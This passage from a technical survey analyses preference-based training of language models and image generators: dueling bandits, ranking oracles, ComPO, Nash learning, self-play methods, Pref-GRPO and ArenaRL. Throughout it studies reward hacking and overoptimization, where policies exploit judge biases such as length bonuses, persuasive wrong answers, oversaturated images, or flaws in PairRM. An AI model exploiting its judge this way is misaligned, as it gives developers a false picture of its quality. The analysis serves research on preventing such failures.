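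The cost may also change during training, for example when users' preferences shift. In *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026) let an adversary choose a new convex cost every round, and measure regret against the best fixed setting. Their method turns each bit into a gradient estimate by multiplying it by d/(2γδ), where δ is the distance from the current setting to the versions compared and γ is the known slope of the judge's response at a tie. The noise in these estimates grows as δ shrinks and adds regret of order √T/δ over T rounds, while their bias grows with δ and adds regret of order δT. Setting δ = T^(−1/4) balances the two, for a total of order T^(3/4).

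At that rate, reducing the average shortfall per round tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the costs are smooth and strongly convex, the regret falls to about √T. *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (Kumagai, 2017) had already reached nearly the same rate for a cost that never changes. Lu and colleagues envision modest uses, such as tuning a decoding setting or the weights in a mixture of rewards.

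### Costs with many valleys

A language model's loss isn't a convex function of its parameters, so convergence theorems usually guarantee only a point where the gradient is close to zero. That point could be the global minimum, a local minimum with a higher loss, or a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

The ranking oracle mentioned earlier comes from *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023), which proved one of the first such results. Its algorithm, ZO-RankSGD, creates m altered versions of the current parameters and has the oracle rank the best k in order. Ranking the top three of five determines nine pairwise comparisons, and the algorithm averages the directions they imply. After T rounds, the expected length of the smallest gradient so far is of order √(d/T), where d is the number of parameters. With 1,000 parameters,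 reaching a length of 0.1 takes about 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

The proof assumes error-free rankings, and under that assumption tiny alterations work best, but Tang and colleagues advise keeping them large enough for people to notice. In their experiment with human feedback, people ranked images from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the algorithm adjusted the random input used to generate the image. After a few rounds, the images had noticeably more detail, but the generator's parameters never changed.

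Policies add another kind of randomness, because the same policy gives different answers each time. Ye (2025), in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm*, studies costs that depend on a random draw. For each draw, the algorithm receives a ranking of altered versions of the current solution, and it moves toward the best quarter and away from the worst quarter. Ye concludes that the algorithm, using rankings, is as efficient as methods that use numerical costs.

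However, rankings can't always replace numbers in this setting. Suppose that increasing a parameter by one unit lowers the cost by 1 in three draws out of four and raises it by 5 in the fourth. The average cost rises by 0.5, but the increase ranks better in three draws out of four. If the cost rose by only 1 in the fourth draw, the average would fall by 0.5, but the rankings would be the same. A guarantee that covers both cases requires information about the sizes of the changes from something other than the rankings, such as the choice of step size.

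### Comparing a policy with its altered copy

Zhang and Ying recover these sizes from disagreement among judges. If the verdicts follow a known formula, a 60% majority implies a smaller difference in reward than a 90% majority does. Their method has no fitted model of the judge, since it estimates a difference between two nearby policies, takes one step and discards the estimate. An update works as follows:

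1. Pick a random direction v and make a copy of the policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a short distance.
2. Sample N pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from the policy and one from the copy.
3. Ask M judges about each pair and record the share p who prefer the copy's answer, keeping p slightly away from 0 and 1.
4. Convert each share into a difference in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is log(p/(1 − p)). Average the differences over the N pairs.
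5. Multiply the average by (d/μ)v to get the gradient estimate, and take a small step in that direction.

In the earlier example, A is the short correct answer and C is the persuasive wrong one. Suppose the policy gives A 90% of the time and C 10%, while the copy gives A 88% and C 12%. Judges prefer C to A 60% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 0.41, so the copy's average reward is higher by 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.008. This difference is small compared with the variation between pairs, so detecting it at two standard errors takes about 2,000 pairs, even if the method is given each pair's true percentage. With enough pairs, the update makes C more likely, even though moving probability from A to C lowers the true value.

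The policy moves away from D, the answer the reward model overrated, because the judges reject D when the copy produces it. The method therefore satisfies premise 2 much better than DPO does. A wrong estimate can misdirect one update, but it doesn't create a faulty reward that the policy can exploit in later updates.

The convergence theorem limits the expected squared length of the gradient, at a step picked at random from the run, to an amount of order

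Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N

Here T is the number of updates and H is the number of decisions in one interaction. The term with T is standard for methods that search in random directions, the term with N comes from variation between pairs, and the term with M comes from the limited number of judges per pair.

For a tiny policy with 1,000 parameters, d² is a million, and pushing the M term below 0.1 takes about 3.6 × 10^15 judgments for each pair, ignoring constants. The theorem requires about d⁸H³/ε⁵ judgments in total, up to a logarithmic factor, to bring the squared gradient below ε. With 1,000 parameters, ε = 0.1 and H = 1, that is about 10^29 judgments.

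These figures come from a worst-case bound, so the method may need fewer judgments. The M term appears because log(p/(1 − p)) is nonlinear, so applying it to noisy percentages gives a slightly biased average. The proof allows for a bias of order 1/√M, which step 5 multiplies by d/μ. But for a true preference of 60%, the bias is only about 0.4/M. With 1,000 judges, that is 0.0004, compared with 0.03 for 1/√M.

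Experiments also suggest that the bound is pessimistic. Zhang and Ying simulated an agent that moves around a grid of 25 squares, some of which carry rewards or penalties. Each move goes in the wrong direction 40% of the time, and an episode lasts 20 moves. All the methods collected 1,000 pairs of episodes between updates and had 1,000 simulated judges assess each pair, which makes a million judgments per update. The final average returns were as follows, with a margin of about 0.09 on each:

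| Method | Return, Bradley–Terry judges |
|---|---|
| Zhang and Ying's main method | 1.94 |
| Their version that alters only some parameters at a time | 1.91 |
| Reward model with PPO | 1.80 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 |
| DPO | −4.13 |

The earlier language model experiments did not compare direct training with a regularly refitted reward model at equal labeling cost. This test comes closer, since the method with a reward model collected as many judged pairs between updates as the direct method did. The direct method did slightly better, though the two margins of error overlap. DPO did badly partly because its formula assumes that the agent's actions have predictable results. That assumption holds when a language model adds words to its own answer, so the gap is weak evidence of how DPO performs in its usual applications.

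Zhang and Ying changed the formula that produced the judges' verdicts and gave the new formula only to their own methods, whose lead grew slightly. They then cut the panel to 100 judges, fewer than the theorem requires. Both of their methods still beat the others, although their results fluctuated more during training. However, the policy had only about 100 parameters. The simulated judges also worked from the true rewards, so the experiment could not reveal any judge error.

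Zhang and Ying acknowledge that their methods may need too many fresh judgments to be practical, and suggest an AI judge as a substitute. They prove convergence only to a stationary point. Their methods also have no exploration strategy, so they may never reach good behavior that the current policy rarely shows.

### ComPO asks stored pairs, not a judge

*ComPO* uses a similar search at the scale of real language models, but avoids the cost of labeling because it works without querying a judge. Its "comparison oracle" is the calculation on stored pairs described earlier. It returns −1 if an alteration makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and +1 otherwise. Like SCOBO, the method tries many random alterations and combines the resulting bits into a direction.

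The oracle's requirement rules out the likelihood displacement seen with DPO, in which both answers can become less likely, but it doesn't restrict where the remaining probability goes. If the preferred answer rises from 10% to 11% and the rejected one falls from 10% to 1%, eight percentage points move to other answers. The oracle classifies this as an improvement even if all eight go to D.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, the extended version of *ComPO*, proves that, with high probability, the basic algorithm reaches at least one policy where the gradient of f is shorter than ε. The number of steps grows as 1/ε², and each step uses on the order of s log(2d/s) comparisons. The theorem doesn't require f to be convex. However, because f is hidden, nobody can tell which of the policies reached has such a small gradient.

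A more serious problem is the assumption that some function f agrees with the oracle on every pair of policies. Consider three policies and the log-likelihoods they give to the answers in one stored pair:

| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | −8 | −9 |
| 3 | −9 | −11 |

Between policies 1 and 2, both likelihoods move the same way, so the oracle finds no improvement in either direction, and f must be equal for the two policies. The same is true of policies 2 and 3, so f must also be equal for policies 1 and 3. But going from policy 1 to policy 3 makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, so f must fall, which contradicts the equality. The assumption therefore fails whenever the model can vary the two likelihoods this freely, as large models presumably can.

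The practical version takes several shortcuts. It first trains with DPO on pairs whose answers differ clearly in likelihood under the reference model, then applies the oracle to the remaining pairs. It alters only the model's output layer, which has 0.13 billion weights in Mistral-7B. It adds up the alterations with their signs, scales the sum to length 1 and sets small entries to zero, instead of solving for the best sparse direction. It skips the update if 20% or fewer of the alterations counted as improvements.

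Each update changes about 1.5 million weights, or 1.2% of the output layer. If the true gradient were concentrated on that many weights, the theorem would require nearly 8 million alterations per step, ignoring a constant, but the main Mistral experiments used 1,600. The small number of changed weights does not show that the gradient is sparse, because a completely random direction would also have about 1.2% of its entries above the threshold.

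The benchmark results for Mistral-7B-Instruct were mixed. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with a baseline's, adding ComPO to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 24.1% to 26.2%. On Arena-Hard, which doesn't adjust for length, the win rate fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. The conference paper attributes this drop to shorter answers, as the average length fell from 513 to 468.

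The 26.2% was the best of five runs. The average was 25.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so the typical gain over DPO was within the variation between runs. The drop on Arena-Hard is also uncertain. When GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DPO scored 10.4% and the ComPO runs averaged 10.8%. Results were better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which rose from 32.6% to 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and barely changed on Arena-Hard. ComPO also improved most scores for models already trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO.

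None of these comparisons measures overoptimization. The standard runs stop after 100 stored pairs, and the main experiments don't track quality against KL divergence as optimization continues. Using 300 pairs instead of 100 raised the average AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.9% to 26.3%, in runs with more alterations per step. The score didn't decline, but the range is too short to reveal the rise and fall that Rafailov and colleagues found for DPO.

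Online ComPO uses its unjudged samples to take smaller steps as the policy drifts from the reference. This raised Gemma-3-4B-it's Arena-Hard score from 57.7% to 63.3%, though two other models gained less than one point. The theory covers a stricter version that rejects any step beyond a fixed KL limit, but the practical version doesn't enforce this limit.

### What the hidden function contains

Like the regret bounds, these theorems measure success by the judge's own standard, here the hidden function f. Kumagai explicitly assumes that a single cost function and a fixed formula determine the probability of every verdict.

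Comparisons do protect against one kind of faulty score. If a judge never errs about f, doubling every value of f or taking its exponential changes no verdict, because the order stays the same. Ye mentions this as a strength of ranking-based methods. A judge with a distorted sense of scale can therefore still lead the search to the right place. But if f ranks C above A, no such rescaling will make it rank A above C.

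To see what a wrong order does, treat f as a score to maximize and write it as f = v + b, where v is the true value and b is the judge's bias. At a stationary point the slopes of f are zero, so

∇v = −∇b

The search stops where the slope of the bias cancels the slope of the true value v. Because v usually still has a slope there, stopping doesn't mean the search has found a good point for v.

Suppose one parameter x sets the length of an answer in hundreds of words. The true value is v = −(x − 2)², which is highest at 200 words, and the judge adds a bonus of b = 4x for length. The judge's score then peaks at 400 words:

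| Length | True value v | Bias b | Judge's score f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| 200 words | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 300 words | −1 | 12 | 11 |
| 400 words | −4 | 16 | 12 |

A search that starts at 100 words improves the answers until they reach 200 words, then makes them worse, and finally settles on answers worse than the originals. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with reward models, but here there is no reward model and every verdict is correct about f. Since f is smooth and strongly concave, the mirror image of strongly convex, the fastest rates apply, and with an error-free judge the search needs only on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons to reach the wrong length.

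A small bias need not do much damage. If the true value curves downward by at least α in every direction, the search ends no further from the true optimum than the slope of the bias divided by α. In the example, the slope is 4 and α is 2, so the bound is 2, or 200 words, which is exactly the excess length. If the bias instead always lies between −B and B, the policy with the highest judge's score falls short of the best true value by at most 2B. Neither bound carries over easily to language models. Their objectives lack the curvature the first requires, and the second applies to the global maximum, while the theorems for nonconvex loss functions guarantee only a stationary point.

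## Preferences that no single score can represent

The example about answer length assumed that every verdict depends on a single hidden function f. The Bradley–Terry model similarly gives each answer one score. Real verdicts need not follow any such function, and when they don't, the fitted scores stay wrong however many judgments developers collect. Methods that work with the comparisons themselves can remove this kind of fit error.

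### Two cases of misfit

Suppose a judge prefers answer X to Y 55% of the time, X to Z 55% of the time, and Y to Z 95% of the time. X beats both other answers, but if labelers compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks Y first.

This happens because the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's total wins, not its record against each rival. The win rates add up to 1.40 for Y, 1.10 for X and 0.50 for Z, and the scores follow the same order: about 0.44, 0 and −0.89. Every predicted win rate is off by 16 points:

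| Pair | Judge | Fit, equal numbers of each pair | Fit, ten times as many X–Y pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X beats Y | 55% | 39% | 53% |
| X beats Z | 55% | 71% | 76% |
| Y beats Z | 95% | 79% | 74% |

In the last column X comes first, although the judge hasn't changed. The switch happens once labelers judge the X–Y pair more than four times as often as each of the other pairs. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that the fitted scores depend on which policy supplied the answers whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce the preferences exactly.

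They also prove that the fit matches each answer's average win rate against that policy. In this example, the fit ranks X first exactly when the policy gives Z less than one time in nine. If the policy gives all three answers equally often, the fitted reward model favors Y. Training the policy on that reward model makes Z rare, and a refit on the new answers ranks X first. So regular refitting can also correct some misfit while keeping scores.

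Cyclic preferences are harder to handle. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 80% of the time. Each answer's win rates against the other two add up to 1.00, so if labelers judge every pair equally often, the fitted scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If labelers judge the X–Y pair twice as often as the others, X gets the highest score. A policy that maximizes this score always gives X, even though X loses to Z 80% of the time.

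DPO fits the same formula, so it has the same problem. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some cyclic preferences, neither standard RLHF nor DPO reaches the von Neumann winner, the mixture of answers that no rival beats more than half the time.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one person ranks three answers Z, X, Y from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them X, Y, Z. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions that would justify the formula: each answer has one true value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's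 biases on two answers always follows the same logistic distribution. Groups with systematically different tastes can easily violate the last assumption.

In the conference version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, so inaccurate probabilities may do no harm. In the first example, the order X, Y, Z agrees with 68% of verdicts and Y, X, Z with 65%, so maximizing agreement would put X first. But their practical alternative trains a classifier to predict whether each answer won its comparison. If every pair is compared equally often, this method ranks answers by average win rate and picks Y again. Their argument also assumes that a true score exists, but when preferences form a cycle, there is no correct order to recover.

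### Training as a game

Another approach drops the score and treats training as a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that its answer wins. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can raise its payoff by changing. In the first example the equilibrium policy always gives X, and in the cycle it gives each answer a third of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang, Liu and Jin with first studying this form of the problem.

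Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, so the first player's payoff becomes

P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π, π₀) + τ · KL(π′, π₀)

where τ is the weight of the penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies with the quantal response equilibrium, an older concept from game theory. The algorithm for finding it, Nash-MD, has two steps per round, with η as the step size:

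1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy: m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · π₀(y)^(ητ).
2. Make answers that beat the blend more likely: π_new(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y beats m)).

The blend matters because a policy that plays only against itself can keep shifting among the same answers. In the cycle, if the policy gives X 60% of the time and Y and Z 20% each, Z wins 62% of its comparisons with the policy, X 50% and Y 38%. Training makes Z more common, which gives Y an advantage, and as Y becomes more common, X gains the advantage again. The pull toward the reference policy damps this cycling.

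After T rounds, the KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). At τ = 0.008, the value used in the experiments, the bound after 10,000 rounds is still 12.5 nats, which is too loose to show that the algorithm gets close to the equilibrium. The theorem applies to an idealized version of the algorithm with a separate probability for every answer, while the experiments used a simpler gradient method.

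Those experiments trained policies to summarize Reddit posts for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2 Large then compared them with a policy trained by standard RLHF, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points:

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the RLHF policy |
|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 48.9% |
| Blend, 12.5% reference | 59.8% |
| Blend, 25% reference | 51.9% |
| Blend, 37.5% reference | 56.1% |
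| Blend, 50% reference | 50.1% |
| Blend, 75% reference | 28.4% |
| Starting policy only | 14.8% |

The 59.8% is the best result from several settings, and the results don't change smoothly with the blend, so variation between runs may explain part of the lead. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that their method is superior.

They suspect "preference hacking" in the last row, meaning that the policy overfitted to its one fixed opponent. The numbers don't support this very well. A policy that had hacked its training objective should do unusually well on that objective and worse with an outside judge. This policy scored 93.3% against the starting policy on its own objective, while the self-play policy scored 98.1%. With PaLM 2 as the outside judge, the fixed-opponent policy scored 94.3%. It may have learned little once it was beating a weak opponent almost every time.

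### One policy playing itself

Swamy and colleagues use the game without a KL penalty. Their method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), has a single policy play both sides, which is possible because the game is symmetric and one player's win is the other's loss. They prove that the average of the policies produced during training approaches the von Neumann winner. In practice, the policy produces several attempts at a task, and the reward for each attempt is the share of the others that it beats. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the policy on these rewards.

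The SPO experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models. The comparison is still useful because both SPO and the reward model it was compared with had access to the judge throughout training. The earlier language model experiments did not match the methods in this way.

With three options and cyclic preferences, SPO found the equilibrium mixture almost exactly, while the policy trained on the reward model typically settled on a single option, even though the reward model was continually refitted. When the judge preferred the attempt with the higher true reward, SPO matched or beat the reward model. But when Swamy and colleagues reversed some of the judge's verdicts at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, since it has no fitted model to average out the noise.

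In another test, the agent had to collect as much reward as possible overall while keeping its reward low in the last quarter of each attempt. SPO succeeded consistently, while training with a reward model often failed. The reward model scored each moment separately, so it couldn't represent a rule that applied only near the end, though a different reward model might have been able to.

### When the preference function is a network

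In its live form, SPO gets preferences directly from the judge. Munos and colleagues describe a version of their method that also does this, using a person's judgment in place of each predicted preference. But in their experiments, the preferences came from a 3-billion-parameter network trained on about 93,000 human comparisons. It correctly predicted 78% of held-out judgments, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. The network did not have to fit a single score to each response, but most of the prediction error remained.

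A pairwise network can represent cycles, and with unlimited data its predictions wouldn't depend on how often each pair appeared. But it still has to extrapolate to answers unlike any in its data, such as the overrated answer D from earlier. Swamy and colleagues note that SPO needs a fitted preference model of this kind if only a fixed dataset is available.

The consequences show up in SPPO, a language model method by Wu and colleagues with a confusingly similar name. In each round, the policy writes five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compares them. If w is an answer's estimated win rate against the current policy, training minimizes

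(log [π_new(y) / π(y)] − η(w − ½))²

Answers that win more than half their comparisons become more likely. There is no penalty for moving away from the original reference policy.

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, ran SPPO on Mistral-7B for nine rounds instead of the usual three, and none of the later rounds improved on the third. They suggest that the policy was overoptimizing against PairRM. Their variant, RSPO, solves a regularized game by adding a penalty for distance from the reference policy to the loss above. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

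| Starting model | SPPO | RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 50.5% | 51.8% |

Tang, Yoon and colleagues tuned the penalty for each model but ran SPPO at its default settings, which may exaggerate the gains. They also found that SPPO with an 8-billion-parameter preference model did about as well on Llama as RSPO with PairRM. This fits their explanation, since a better preference model should have fewer flaws to exploit.

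Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, identified one of PairRM's errors. It often gives near-certain verdicts on pairs of answers that mean almost the same thing, and SPPO then trains the policy to reproduce those verdicts. Their correction shrinks the win rate toward 50% as the similarity S between the two answers increases:

w_new = ½ + (1 − S)(w − ½)

Chen and colleagues' correction reduces a 95% win rate to 54.5% when the two answers have a similarity of 0.9. They also add a term that keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart. On Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B fell from 31.0% after one round of SPPO to 29.8% after three, while the corrected method rose from 30.0% to 31.5%. SPPO's 1.2-point drop is small, although Chen and colleagues call it a severe collapse, and the same SPPO models improved from 31.7% to 38.8% on AlpacaEval 2.

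If developers define PairRM as the judge, SPPO has no fit error. PairRM's mistakes about similar answers would then count as judge error, but the policy would learn the same things from them.

### The case for win rate

If scores can misrepresent preferences, developers need another measure of success. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone. They impose two conditions:

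- For a single prompt, answer and rival answer, the evaluation must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the answer.
- Across many prompts and answers, it must weight each case by how often it occurs.

They prove that the only measures satisfying both are averages of h(P(answer beats rival)) for some increasing function h. If h(p) = p, the measure is the ordinary win rate. If h(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), it is the average difference in reward, provided the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

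Maximizing reward and maximizing win rate can lead to different policies even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three answers have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give the first answer twice as often as the second. A policy that gives only those two answers has an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for one that always gives the third. Yet the third answer wins 50.5% of its comparisons with the mixture.

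A win rate also depends on the rival. In the first example, Y wins 95% of the time against a policy that always gives Z, while X wins 55%, so Y looks much better than X. But against a policy that always gives X, Y wins only 45% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem assumes a given rival. The game methods avoid having to choose one by looking for a policy that performs well against every rival.

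Neither approach corrects for judge error. In the running example, a policy that always gives the persuasive but wrong answer C wins 63% of comparisons with the reference policy, while one that always gives the correct answer A wins 53%. By the theorem, win rates are the only kind of measure that preference data alone can justify, so detecting the mistake about C requires information from outside the data.

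### How much misfit matters in practice

None of these papers measures how often cycles occur in real judgments of language model answers. Ordinary datasets can hardly reveal cycles, because finding one requires at least three answers to the same prompt, all compared with one another. Sun and colleagues point out that labelers typically compare each answer only once. A score model could then fit every pair separately, and any misfit arises only because the network must give similar answers similar scores.

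Prediction accuracy gives indirect evidence of how common preference cycles are. A cycle in which each answer beats the next 80% of the time would lower any single ranking's accuracy by 20 points on the pairs involved. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Zhang and Ranganath's pairwise model reached 85.2% accuracy and their Bradley–Terry model 81.4%. On OpenAssistant data, where annotators had ranked all the answers to a prompt, the Bradley–Terry model did better, with 82.8% against 80.5%. Strong cycles are therefore probably not widespread in these data. But a model can misrepresent preferences in ways that matter and lose little accuracy, since ranking Y above X in the first example lowers accuracy by only about 3 points.

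Munos and colleagues mention that optimizing preferences directly might avoid reward hacking. Testing this would require fitting a score model and a pairwise model to the same judge's verdicts, training a policy on each, and tracking the judge's opinion of the policies as they moved away from the reference policy. None of the experiments above did this. SPPO's stalled progress suggests that a pairwise model can be overoptimized too.

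Zhang and Ranganath ran a test that removed the fitted model. They used a trained network as the "oracle" judge, relabeled their data with it, and trained Pythia-2.8B policies on a Bradley–Terry model, a pairwise model or the oracle itself. The oracle also evaluated the results, so policies trained on it faced no fitting error, including misfit. Across 12 settings for each, the best oracle-trained policy won 68.4% of comparisons with the starting model on the Anthropic data, and the best Bradley–Terry policy won 70.5%. On OpenAssistant, both won 66.7%. How well training minimized its loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of preference model did, so in these runs the difficulty of optimization mattered more than fitting errors.

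## Relative and absolute scores from the same judge

A judge that can compare two answers can usually also score each one separately. Several recent papers argue that developers should use comparisons even when scores are available, because comparisons are harder for a policy to exploit. Most of these papers modify GRPO, so their arguments depend on how GRPO turns scores into updates.

### What GRPO does with a score

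For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, gets a score r for each one, and computes

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The group average replaces the separate network that PPO trains to predict the expected reward. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probabilities and usually includes a KL penalty.

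Dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on the same scale but throws away information about how much the answers differ. Scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 give advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.705 give the same advantages. If the differences in the second group are noise, the noise affects the policy as much as a real difference in quality would.

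Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking in image generators. Reward models tend to give nearly equal scores to images made from the same prompt. GRPO then magnifies the small gaps between those scores, along with any small bias in the reward model. *Pref-GRPO* instead rewards each image with its win rate against the rest of its group, the kind of reward that SPO uses. With groups of eight, the extra comparisons raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

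### Dark and oversaturated images

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. When they used scores from HPSv2, a model of human preferences about images, the scores kept rising but the images became badly oversaturated from around step 160. Adding a second model's scores to HPSv2's reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark. Pref-GRPO, which used win rates from the pairwise model UnifiedReward-Think, produced neither the oversaturation nor the darkening.

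It also did better on benchmarks. UniGenBench, which Wang and colleagues built, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images match detailed prompts. In a sample of 400 checks, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators 83% of the time. GenEval is an older, broadly similar test.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 |
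| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 |

The fourth row is the most informative because it changes the form of the reward but keeps the reward model. Wang and colleagues scored each image with UnifiedReward, then used the share of other images in its group that it outscored as the reward. The drift toward dark images was much weaker than with the raw scores. But the benchmark score rose only 0.7 points above the result of training on raw scores, compared with 5.8 points for Pref-GRPO. Most of Pref-GRPO's gain therefore came from using a different reward model.

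The evidence of drift comes from looking at sample images. Three quality metrics not used in training rose in every run, including the runs that Wang and colleagues consider hacked. For instance, training on HPSv2 raised the average score on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, from 1.27 to 1.34. Either these metrics don't detect oversaturation, or improvements elsewhere outweighed it.

### Does ranking remove the illusion?

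The four nearly equal scores show what changes when GRPO uses win rates instead:

| Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.705 | 1.60 | 100% | 1.34 |
| 0.702 | 0 | 67% | 0.45 |
| 0.701 | −0.53 | 33% | −0.45 |
| 0.700 | −1.07 | 0% | −1.34 |

The top answer's advantage falls by about a sixth. The average squared advantage is 1 in both columns because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues count the wider spread of win rates as a benefit, but this division removes the difference in spread. Even if the four answers are equally good, training on win rates teaches the policy to prefer one of them.

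Ranking reduces the influence of outliers but increases the influence of noise among the other images. Suppose that in a group of eight, one image scores 0.80 because of a flaw in the reward model, while the other seven score almost exactly 0.70. The outlier's advantage is about 2.65 when computed from scores and 1.53 when computed from win rates, so ranking reinforces a rare exploit less. But the second-place image's advantage rises from about −0.38 to 1.09, even though that image is hardly different from the one in last place.

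The limit also depends on the verdicts forming a consistent order, which a pairwise model doesn't guarantee. If one image beats the other seven, and each of those seven beats three of the other six, the winner's advantage is 2.65 again.

Converting scores to win rates preserves the order of the images, so it cannot remove a bias toward darker ones. The weaker drift in the fourth row of the benchmark table probably reflects a weaker push toward extreme images, though this is an inference. Wang and colleagues compared the runs by training step, not by KL divergence, so the drift might have returned with longer training.

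The conversion also preserves the judge's errors. In a group with one copy each of A, B and C from the running example, the persuasive wrong answer C has an advantage of 1.22 whether the rewards are expected win rates or the fitted Bradley–Terry scores.

Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random during training. Pref-GRPO's UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9, still higher than the score of any run trained on scores. But random reversals are a mild test because they give the policy no consistent error to exploit.

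### Tournaments for agents

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in language model agents, which use tools over many steps to plan a trip or research a question. As the policy improves, its attempts become more alike and their scores bunch together. For one example query, repeated scores of the same attempt varied about as much as scores of different attempts. The paper calls this "discriminative collapse".

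ArenaRL replaces the scores with a tournament. A judge reads two attempts side by side, including the reasoning and the tool calls, and rates both. It then repeats the exercise with the order reversed. Comparing all pairs among 16 attempts would take 120 matches, so the default format uses 30:

1. The policy produces one attempt by always choosing its most likely next word, and the judge compares the other 15 with it.
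2. The results determine a seeding, which keeps strong attempts from meeting early.
3. A knockout tournament of 15 matches determines the final ranking.

The ranks become evenly spaced rewards between 0 and 1, which go through GRPO's usual normalization. In tests with groups of eight, the seeded knockout reached an average win rate of 32.5% against baseline trips, compared with 32.9% for playing every match and 27.8% for comparing each attempt only with the first one.

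With groups of 16, ArenaRL won 41.8% of comparisons on the travel benchmark, while GRPO with scores won 16.4%, the same as before reinforcement learning. On the research benchmark, ArenaRL produced a valid answer in 99% of attempts and GRPO in 17%. Counting only those attempts, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 25.2%.

These gaps overstate the effect of comparing. The judge saw the reasoning and tool calls in ArenaRL but only the final answers in GRPO. In a follow-up, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, gave GRPO and Pref-GRPO the same judge, the same 8-billion-parameter starting model and only the final answers. Pref-GRPO won 32.2% on the travel benchmark against GRPO's 16.4%, so comparing seems to help even without the extra information. But it also used far more judging:

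| Method | Judge calls for eight groups of 16 | Travel win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 128 | 16.4% |
| Pref-GRPO | 960 | 32.2% |
| ArenaRL | 240 | 35.9% |

Each win rate in Pref-GRPO averages 15 verdicts, while each score in GRPO comes from a single call. A fairer comparison would have averaged seven or eight scores per answer, reducing the noise that Zhang, Chen and colleagues complain about. ArenaRL needed fewer calls than Pref-GRPO, but its judge again saw the whole attempt.

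Neither paper measured reward hacking directly. GRPO's failure to improve on the travel benchmark is consistent with a noisy training signal, but a policy can also stagnate without exploiting anything. Two AI judges determined the win rates, and one of them, Qwen3-Max, had also supplied the training rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that AI and human evaluations agreed 73.9% of the time, and conclude that the gains don't just reflect overfitting to the training judge. This is some reassurance, but a stronger test would have checked whether agreement fell during training, as it does when a policy learns to exploit its judge.

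### Comparing against thresholds and fixed references

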